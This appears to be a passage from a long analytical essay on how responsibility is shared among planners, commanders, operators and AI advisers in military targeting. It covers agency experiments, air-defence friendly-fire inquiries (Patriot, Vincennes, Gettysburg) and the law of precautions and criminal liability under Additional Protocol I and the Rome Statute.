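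One explanation is that commanders know they are responsible without feeling like the cause. Another is that the timing measure depends partly on moving one's own finger, which the commanders never did. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, so it gives only limited support to the idea that responsibility disappears between the two people. The women did order slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they chose to give as free agents (29.2).

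### Passing an order on, to a person or a robot

Many commanders also receive orders. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes two studies of this position, again with real shocks and small payments. Participants either decided what to order or passed on the experimenter's instruction. When they decided what to order, they gave the order to a person or to a robot that did not look human.

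In the first study, participants watched the victim's hand while researchers scanned their brains. Activity in regions associated with empathy was equally low in commanders and intermediaries, and lower than in a different group of people who had delivered shocks themselves in an earlier experiment. The researchers left 12 of the 40 participants out of the brain analysis because they had given too few shocks. The 23 who were included may therefore have been unusually willing to hurt someone.

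The second study measured sense of agency and electrical brain activity. Commanders and intermediaries showed a similar sense of agency, whether a person or the robot carried out the order. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that commanders might feel more like the author of the act when no other human stood between them and the victim. One brain response to the shock was stronger when the robot carried out the order, which may mean that participants paid more attention to the victim's pain. A commander who sends a machine might therefore react somewhat more to the harm without feeling any more in control of it.

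Intermediaries said they felt much less responsible than commanders did, so the participants' own ratings again differed from the indirect measure. The paper also cites experiments from the 1970s in which people more readily obeyed orders to hurt someone when they only had to pass the orders on.

A later brain-imaging study by Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) tested officer cadets and civilians as both agents and commanders, acting freely or under orders. Orders reduced the sense of agency in both roles, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that commanders and intermediaries did not differ. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the brain scans showed no difference between cadets and civilians. The researchers conclude that people's daily environment has little influence on how the brain handles such decisions, but failing to find a difference is not strong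 evidence that none exists.

### Privates and officer cadets

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used the timing measure and found differences between military groups. They first compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior officer cadets. Both groups gave shocks, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. The civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders. The cadets showed no such drop, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. It made no difference whether the experimenter was an officer or a civilian.

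A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Like the civilians, the senior cadets showed more agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The privates' estimates hardly changed between the two conditions. The privates also had a weaker brain response than the senior cadets to the tone that followed each key press, which suggests that they paid less attention to the results of their actions.

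The researchers think that years of obeying orders may weaken the sense of agency and that officer training may restore it. Selection does not seem to explain the result, because junior cadets who stayed at the academy had shown less agency than those who later left. But nobody followed the same people from their first year to their last, and privates and officer cadets may differ in education and background as well as in training.

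The person who launches a weapon may be a junior soldier with years of practice in obeying. If the pattern holds, this soldier may feel little authorship even of free choices, which matters if an army relies on him or her to object to a bad order. However, the study did not test whether privates are less willing to refuse orders.

### Whether everyone feels less responsible

The ratings from these experiments only partly support an argument sometimes made by critics of AI in targeting, that splitting a decision among several people and machines leaves everyone feeling less responsible. All the scores in the table, including the Belgian drone operators', are on a 0-to-100 scale, but the participants and questions differed, so small gaps between rows mean little.

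| Position | Felt responsibility out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chooses freely and presses the key | 89 |
| Drone operator deciding without AI | 88 |
| Drone operator deciding with AI advice | 85 |
| Orders someone else to act | 81 or 82 |
| Passes on someone else's order | 56 |
| Presses the key under orders | 41 |

People who make a decision feel responsible for it, whether they have an AI adviser, a subordinate or neither. People who obey or relay someone else's decision feel much less responsible. Self-reported responsibility mostly moves up the chain of command to whoever decides.

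The timing results are more discouraging, since commanders showed little sense of agency even when they gave the orders. But the results for commanders are inconsistent, and it is unclear how well the measure reflects responsibility when someone else presses the key.

A real chain of command may also have no one in the position of the free commander. An operator may think that headquarters decided, while a commander at headquarters may feel that he only passed on a recommendation from his staff, who got it from the software. If everyone in the chain feels like an intermediary, they could all feel less responsible. The experiments make this plausible, but participants were always told who was free to choose, which may not be clear in a targeting headquarters.

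### Feeling responsible and being right

A lower sense of responsibility would matter most if it led to worse decisions, but there is little evidence that it does. Holbrook and colleagues measured accuracy but not how responsible people felt. The shock experiments measured responsibility, but their tasks had no correct answer. In the Belgian test of time pressure, participants felt slightly less responsible with AI, but the researchers found no change in how often participants attacked.

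People can also feel responsible and still be wrong. A conscientious officer with an outdated file may check it twice, accept full responsibility and approve a school as a target. An officer who feels detached may approve a valid target because the system's list happened to be good. Training that makes officers feel responsible may encourage them to check more carefully, but it does not give them new information.

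The shock experiments involve real pain but not war. Participants had agreed to take part, knew that the shocks would do no lasting harm, and in some studies also took a turn as the victim. A soldier has enemies, comrades to protect, a legal duty to obey lawful orders and possibly months of fatigue. Nobody gets hurt in the drone simulations, although the setting is military. Both methods leave out important parts of combat because researchers cannot ethically give soldiers random bad advice in a real battle.

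People who carry out orders also differ in how much they know about the harm. The agent in the first shock experiment sat face to face with the victim and knew as much about the harm as the commander standing nearby, while Ekelhof's F-16 pilot could not see the target at all. The low ratings given by people who pressed the key under orders may therefore underestimate how detached an operator can feel, though a drone crew who watch a house for hours before a strike might feel more involved than either the agent or the pilot.

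### An operator, a commander and an AI adviser together

None of these experiments puts an operator, a commander and an AI adviser in the same chain of command. The robot in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* carried out orders but gave no advice. The cadets in the three-month study worked with an adviser in a command exercise, but each answered the final dilemma alone.

Kahn and colleagues explain that if senior officers write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an operator may make mistakes by following those procedures, without showing any personal bias. The researchers suggest that team-based laboratory experiments could test this.

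In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey make a similar case for testing the AI itself. AI companies mostly evaluate language models in controlled conditions that reveal little about how a model will affect a headquarters under time pressure. Shoker and Dorsey want armed forces to test the model together with its data, its users, the command structure and the speed at which they must all work. Language models may also influence people differently from the advisers in these experiments, whose advice the researchers largely fixed in advance. If a model can answer an officer's objections, the officer might discover its mistakes or might be persuaded to drop a correct doubt.

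Researchers could study shared responsibility without real weapons. One participant could act as commander and set the AI's threshold, and another could act as operator and receive the targets that passed it. Researchers could show some operators the original images and give others only coordinates, then count the wrong attacks and ask both participants how responsible they felt. They could also change the threshold without telling the operator, to measure how many of the wrong attacks came from the commander's choice and how many from the operator's failure to question it.

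## Air defence and decisions made in seconds

Air defence has put operators, commanders and automated systems in the same decision chain for decades, and accident inquiries have recorded what information each had when something went wrong. The roles differ from those in an air strike because nobody can vet an incoming missile days in advance. Headquarters has to make most of its decisions before there is a target. It issues standing orders on when crews may fire and maintains the air picture, a shared record of the aircraft and missiles that sensors have detected. It also either approves each engagement or delegates that authority. The crew applies the orders to whatever appears on the screen, sometimes within a minute.

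The operator sees a track, which is an object the radar is following, and the system's classification of it. The classification depends on speed, height and course, and on identification friend or foe (IFF). An IFF interrogator sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that does not reply could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

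### Standing permission to fire

Headquarters limits a crew's freedom to fire mainly through weapon control orders. American and other NATO forces use three.

| Order | What the crew may fire at | Danger to a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | High |
| Weapons tight | Only targets they have identified as hostile | Low, unless something else makes it look hostile |
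| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Low, unless it seems to be attacking |

A commander might choose "weapons free" when expecting a large attack with no friendly aircraft in the area, and "weapons hold" while friendly aircraft are returning to base.

Under centralised control, headquarters must also approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, the crew may engage whatever the orders allow, while headquarters watches and steps in to prevent mistakes. Headquarters is then on the loop, much like a person supervising an autonomous weapon. A crew that loses contact with headquarters operates autonomously, which here means its commander takes full responsibility for deciding what to engage, within the standing orders that still apply.

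All three orders leave the crew free to defend itself. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signals, so a radar crew that sees one approaching is probably the target and has little time to ask for permission to fire. If the rules let the crew fire without asking at any track classified as an anti-radiation missile, "weapons hold" will not protect a friendly aircraft that the system has misclassified as one.

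### A Tornado over Kuwait

An American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado in this way on 23 March 2003, during the first days of the invasion of Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when the missile hit, killing the pilot and the navigator.

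The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the classification criteria and the self-defence rules allowed them to fire, so they did. A person authorised the launch, but nearly all the evidence for it came from the software.

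The Tornado's flight path had met the software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Whoever programmed the criteria had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft descending towards its base could meet those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused more on generic threats than on Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing. Waiting was therefore the crew's best check, but they had been trained to engage early.

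The Tornado's crew didn't know that their IFF transponder had a fault. It was most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any interrogation during the mission. The air force had procedures for returning without a working transponder, but the crew had no reason to use them.

### What headquarters could have supplied

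The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links. They therefore lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

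They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The inquiry suspected that the poor link to headquarters had made the codes harder to obtain, and it counted their absence as a contributory factor. But the codes would have helped only if the fault in the Tornado's transponder was partial, because a total loss of power would have stopped it from replying in any mode.

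The people who planned the routes home could also have prevented the accident. The Tornado might have flown a different route if they had taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's batteries. The inquiry recommended closer coordination between the organisations that planned the use of airspace and those that ran operations.

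A last-minute request for approval might have achieved little. The crew would have had to relay it through the other battery, and an officer at battalion headquarters would have needed time to find the Tornado and identify it. Headquarters could have helped more by supplying the codes and the air picture before the Tornado turned for home.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. That is fair, but it does not make everyone equally responsible. People outside the battery had decided on the criteria, the rules, the training and the routes, and the crew could not have changed any of them in a minute.

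### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed this incident and two others involving Patriot in the same war. In the second, the system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. In the third, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter's pilot bombed a radar in response. The board says the aircraft's crew believed the battery was the enemy's.

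The board judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

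Under those conditions, even a very small error rate can be serious. Two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But only nine real missiles were engaged, so 18 per cent of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. If the error rate stayed the same while an enemy fired 500 missiles and friendly aircraft flew only 1,000 sorties, the expected number of mistaken engagements would be 0.05, and almost every missile symbol would be right. How far a crew should trust the symbol therefore depends partly on how many friendly aircraft are flying, which headquarters should know better than the crew does.

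The board also found that Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It said air defence systems were a long way from routinely sharing and matching their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

Its main remedy for Patriot was more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The changes to displays and training matter most. The Tornado inquiry describes a Patriot crew that already decided whether to fire, so another confirmation step would have made no difference unless the crew also had a reason to doubt the symbol on their display.

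### The Vincennes

When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew misreported information that the ship's system had recorded correctly. On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

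The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately, recording a steady climb and a civilian identification friend or foe (IFF) code, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). But one operator had left his IFF equipment set to the area around the airport while the airliner flew on. He picked up a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

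20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the sailor coordinating tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. A medical team that studied the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The captain's air warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he trusted his colleagues and passed on the report. The captain's large screen could not display altitude in real time.

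The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. Crowe also pointed out that without the F-14 report the crew would have kept the original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and would probably have acted in the same way.

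About three minutes before firing, the captain told the task force commander, whose ship was in Bahrain, that he intended to engage an F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. His staff had no usable live data link, kept the civilian flight schedules in another office, and had too little time to verify the identification. The commander's agreement therefore rested on the ship's own report and was not an independent check.

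Other officers judged the aircraft more accurately. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, decided that it was no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. His decision was also easier because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

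The captain had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and waited until it was about 10 miles away. The delay did not help, because neither he nor his adviser used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

The investigators found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy and said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crist sent the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn after Crowe advised against it. American officers were judging other American officers, without the flight recorder or other evidence that Iran could have supplied.

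### The Gettysburg

The Navy was harsher on the captain of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, which fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. Both jets were approaching the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman to land. The cruiser's crew mistook the first for one of the anti-ship cruise missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were firing at the ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the two people in that jet watched the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

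The Gettysburg, the ship that fired, was in charge of air defence for the whole carrier group, so it was also responsible for much of the air picture. That picture was poor. Link 16, a data link for sharing the positions of aircraft and ships, had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. IFF worked only intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was down. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

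The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that night's attack on Yemen. People on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's codeword for possible friendly fire. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

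Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him understand it. Unlike the Patriot crew, he could have found out about the faulty equipment and his team's weaknesses and allowed for them. But the investigators also thought that people at several levels could have prevented the engagement.

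A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. A senior official says in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* that all the operators involved faced some form of accountability, which could range from requalifying for watch duty to proceedings under military law. The Navy has not published the outcomes, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the blame between the captain and his crew.

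### Friendly fire in 2026

Investigators have yet to explain several shootings during the war with Iran. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter is thought to be responsible, so the case may not involve a ground-based missile crew.

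In December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16, whose pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Published accounts of the two incidents do not yet show what the crews saw on their displays or who gave permission to fire.

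### Automation without machine learning

New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* discusses the Patriot and Gettysburg cases alongside the losses over Kuwait. But the Patriot system of 2003 and the Aegis system of 1988 were automated and did not use modern machine learning. The published findings on the Gettysburg list faulty IFF and data links, poor training and human decisions as causes, and do not mention a learned classifier.

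The RAF inquiry could examine the criteria that the Tornado had met and find them too broad. A classifier that has learned from examples may have no readable list of criteria, so investigators might have to test it on many similar tracks to find out why it made a mistake. Such a classifier might also have been better than the old software at distinguishing a descending jet from a missile, if its training data had included enough flights of that kind.

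Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it examines enough friendly aircraft, so the 41,000 sorties would still be a problem with either kind of software. A crew might also still not know that a sensor had failed. Machine learning could spread errors faster if an army sent the same faulty update to all its batteries at once.

### Whether waiting costs lives

Supporters of human-on-the-loop weapons argue that people may die while a system waits for approval. This argument is serious for ballistic missiles, because they arrive fast and an enemy can fire many at once. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks required a largely automatic design, but the loss of the Navy jet shows that a system can mistake a jet for a missile.

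Holding fire has also cost lives, and fear of repeating such a loss can make crews readier to shoot. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules emphasising that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Investigators of the Iran Air disaster listed the attack on the Stark among the influences on the Vincennes captain's decision to fire.

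More recently, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. An Army inquiry found that the drone had evaded US defences, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). The attack shows how deadly a missed interception can be, but there is no report that anyone was waiting for permission to fire.

Whether a crew should fire depends heavily on what else might be in the sky. Suppose that a real missile would kill ten people if the crew held fire, while a mistaken shot would kill the two people in a friendly jet. Counting only these deaths, firing saves lives on average if the chance of a real missile is above one in six. Now suppose that a ship would lose 37 people in an attack, as the Stark did, but that the track might be an airliner carrying 290. The chance of a real attack would then have to be above about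 89 per cent. A standing order that suits a missile battery under an empty sky could therefore be disastrous for a ship beneath an air route.

The calculation assumes that the crew must decide immediately and will learn nothing by waiting. Over Kuwait, a short delay would probably have changed the classification. The Vincennes captain did delay, but the extra time did not help because no one checked the altitude.

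A person decided to fire at the Tornado, the airliner and the Super Hornets. Mandatory approval takes time and does not prevent such mistakes if the crew simply accepts the classification, as the Defense Science Board found that Patriot operators had learned to do. Supporters of on-the-loop operation could therefore say that these cases do not count against it. But on-the-loop operation relies on the same crew to notice a wrong classification and stop the weapon, often in even less time, and an operator who would approve firing at a false missile symbol is unlikely to veto it.

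Commanders can vary the arrangement with the threat. They could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles during a heavy attack, but require a second look at anything that might be an aircraft while friendly aircraft are returning. If the track turned out to be a real anti-radiation missile, the second look would use up part of the minute the crew has to respond. Headquarters would be accepting a greater risk to the crew to protect the aircraft, and it would have to make that choice before a missile or an aircraft appeared on the radar.

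## Legal duties and liability of planners, commanders and operators

The inquiries into those shootings looked mainly at what caused them, rather than whether anyone broke the law. When an attack may harm civilians, the legal analysis starts with Article 57 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which sets out the precautions attackers must take. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, but most lawyers regard its main precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

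### Checking a target and calling off an attack

Article 57 places the first group of duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and drop the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

A separate paragraph requires an attack to stop "if it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, as hospitals are, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This rule uses the passive voice, so it does not specify who must stop the attack.

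Planners have to look for errors, but the duty to cancel an attack starts only when someone has information that reveals an error. The F-16 pilot bombing through cloud would not breach the duty to cancel by failing to discover that families had moved into the compound. The planners might breach their duty if nobody had looked at the compound for a week.

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that planners must use the best means reasonably available to verify a target, though they do not have to be certain. They must get more information if they are in doubt, and check again if time passes between the plan and the attack. Bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003, which relied on tracing satellite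 phones. A phone's location does not prove who is holding it, a weakness that also appeared in the Israeli accounts of Lavender.

Quéguiner thinks everyone in the chain is liable for their own part. Intelligence services answer for unreliable information, and commanders answer for a bad decision on good information if they were incompetent, negligent or acting in bad faith. Liability is harder to settle when a commander relied on bad information that he could have checked. The commander himself has a duty to do everything feasible, so an analyst's mistake does not excuse him if he had the time and means to discover it.

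### How far the duties reach down the chain

Whether the first group of duties applies to an operator depends more on the job than on rank. A drone crew that finds a target and chooses to attack it is deciding upon an attack, while a crew that receives coordinates for a target approved by headquarters is usually only carrying one out. Until 2005, Switzerland maintained a reservation that the precautions bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. Most delegations at the conference that drafted the Protocol wanted Article 57 to cover junior officers too, because these officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians in close combat.

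Quéguiner reads the duty to cancel an attack as binding every member of the armed forces who learns something during an operation that the planners did not know. For example, if a crew sent to bomb a command centre sees a red cross on the roof, they must hold off, report it and ask their superiors to confirm the target. They may not attack unless they receive further information showing that it is military. The duty can continue after launch. In 1999 a NATO pilot attacking a radar site in Yugoslavia noticed a church nearby and steered his weapon into the woods.

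It is harder to expect an operator to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. If planners want to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an army, a tank driver at one bridge cannot know how much that bridge matters. A commentary by Michael Bothe and colleagues therefore argues that only the people who gave the orders could be criminally responsible in such a case. Quéguiner agrees that the military advantage has to be judged across the whole operation, but disputes this conclusion. He argues that a driver who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians shelter under the bridge must at least pause to let them leave or ask for his orders to be confirmed, since the planners may not know the civilians are there.

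When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it limited the duty to cancel to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, according to its declaration in the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The practical condition is reasonable, because nobody can call back a missile that accepts no commands after launch. The authority condition is more troubling, because an army could shrink the duty by giving its operators no authority to pause. The tank driver who saw the crowd would then have to fire or disobey. Britain could avoid this by treating anyone who controls the trigger as having authority to wait long enough to ask.

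Much depends on what an operator working with AI sees on the screen. A warning about old data, like those reported at Minab, gives whoever is deciding on the attack a reason to check further, even though it does not make it apparent that a building is a school.

### What a reasonable commander does with AI advice

Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information, not by what turned out to be true. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the test for excessive harm in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The test was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

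States describe that information differently in their declarations. Britain refers to information "reasonably available" at the time and Austria to information "actually available", while Belgium includes whatever the commander could feasibly have obtained. The wording could matter to an officer who saw a recommendation with a confidence score but never opened the reports behind it. He would have to answer for the reports' contents under the Belgian wording, but could argue under the Austrian wording that only what he had seen counted. A court might well find, however, that a report he could have opened with one click was available.

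A commander who follows AI advice would therefore need to know roughly how well the system performs on this kind of target, how old its data are, and whether any independent evidence supports the recommendation. Good results in general tests are not enough. The international lawyer Marta Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025; AWS means autonomous weapon systems) that an accuracy rate comes from one sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. She adds that states have not agreed on how many errors are tolerable.

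The law also sets no percentage of doubt above which an attack is forbidden. The Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, but Britain applies this presumption only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. A 10 per cent chance that a man is a civilian would be hard to dismiss if an analyst could settle the matter in an hour. But if the man seemed about to launch a rocket at a town, waiting an hour might not be feasible.

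The same standard can oblige a commander to use AI. Quéguiner argues that a state need not buy the most precise weapons or the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but must use what it already has when practical. If a headquarters has software to compare old and new images of a building in minutes, a commander who skips the comparison without a good reason has probably not done everything feasible. Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis, which a sufficiently good machine could carry out without human judgement. Even if they are right, a person would still have to decide that the machine was good enough.

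For targets that appear suddenly, Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it still allows real precautions. He cites a Human Rights Watch finding that in Iraq in 2003, American estimates of civilian harm usually worked well for planned targets but not for sudden ones, because staff had too little time. AI could help by speeding up the analysis, unless commanders used the time saved to attack more targets, as they did in Iran.

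### Four routes to criminal liability

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime, and an officer can be careless enough to deserve dismissal without having committed a war crime. The most serious war crimes, called grave breaches, include launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian loss, according to ICRC training material. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), criminalizes intentionally directing attacks at civilians and, in wars between states, launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive.

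| Basis of liability | Whom it may fit | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Direct perpetration | The operator, or an officer who commits the crime through others | The person carried out the crime with the required intent and knowledge |
| Ordering | The commander who approves the attack | The person gave the order and intended the crime or knew it would follow |
| Contributing to a group's crime | Staff or suppliers | The person contributed intentionally, either to further the group's criminal purpose or knowing that it meant to commit the crime |
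| Command responsibility | A superior who did not order the crime | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it |

Only command responsibility rests on a failure to act. Under Article 86 of the Protocol, superiors are liable if they knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures within their power. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, to stop breaches and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings afterwards.

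Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders because it covers those who should have known about the crimes in the circumstances, even if no report reached them. But the prosecutor must also show that the commander had effective control over the forces and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to deal with his troops' crimes in another country while commanding from a distance.

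Command responsibility also has a limit: a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one. This matters a great deal for AI. If a reviewer honestly mistakes a school for a naval building, the reviewer has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The commander therefore cannot be convicted under Article 28 for failing to prevent that crime, even if he ran a dangerously careless headquarters.

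An operator might plead that he was following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows this defence only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a set of coordinates does not look unlawful, so a pilot with no reason to doubt it could probably use the defence, although he would hardly need it because he would also lack criminal intent. The defence fails for a crew who can see that the target is a working hospital.

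An officer who approved a bad recommendation could not use the defence of superior orders merely because software had made the recommendation, since software cannot give a superior's order. He might have a better argument if a general had ordered reviewers to accept everything above a given score, and the general would then also have to explain that order.

### When everyone relied on somebody else

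Suppose an analyst knows that the file on a building is out of date but doesn't know that anyone plans to attack the building. A planner puts the building on a target list because the file describes it as a barracks. A lawyer approves an attack on a barracks, a commander signs, and a crew fires. Together, they knew enough to stop the attack, but criminal courts do not combine the knowledge of several people. A prosecutor has to prove what an individual defendant knew, and everyone after the analyst can say that he believed the person before him.

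Bo quotes the law scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how this works even without AI. The person who prepares the target may feel that the commander pushed him into an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander may believe the strike was within the limits and rested on good information. Both can blame a flaw in the file. AI adds another source for people to rely on, and those who built or tested it could also become defendants.

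In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) think the central question is often whether an operator who relied on faulty AI intelligence made a reasonable mistake of fact. Under the Rome Statute, however, even an unreasonable mistake can clear a defendant if it was genuine and meant that he lacked the required intent. Judges may still treat the unreasonableness of a mistake as evidence of what the defendant knew. They may doubt, for example, that an officer who ignored three warnings was really mistaken.

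A prosecutor might try to rely on what a commander knew about a whole list of targets. If 2 per cent of the entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 targets is wrong is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, or 87 per cent

The probability that a list of 500 targets contains at least one mistake is over 99.99 per cent, so a commander who approves it can be practically certain that it contains one. This might seem enough to establish knowledge under the Rome Statute, which includes awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

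A commander's calculation that some targets will be wrong probably is not enough to prove an intentional attack on civilians, because he hopes that every target is valid and does not know which one is wrong. It is better evidence that he failed to take precautions. If he knew that an easy check would have removed most of the errors and refused to order it, a court that accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt might convict him.

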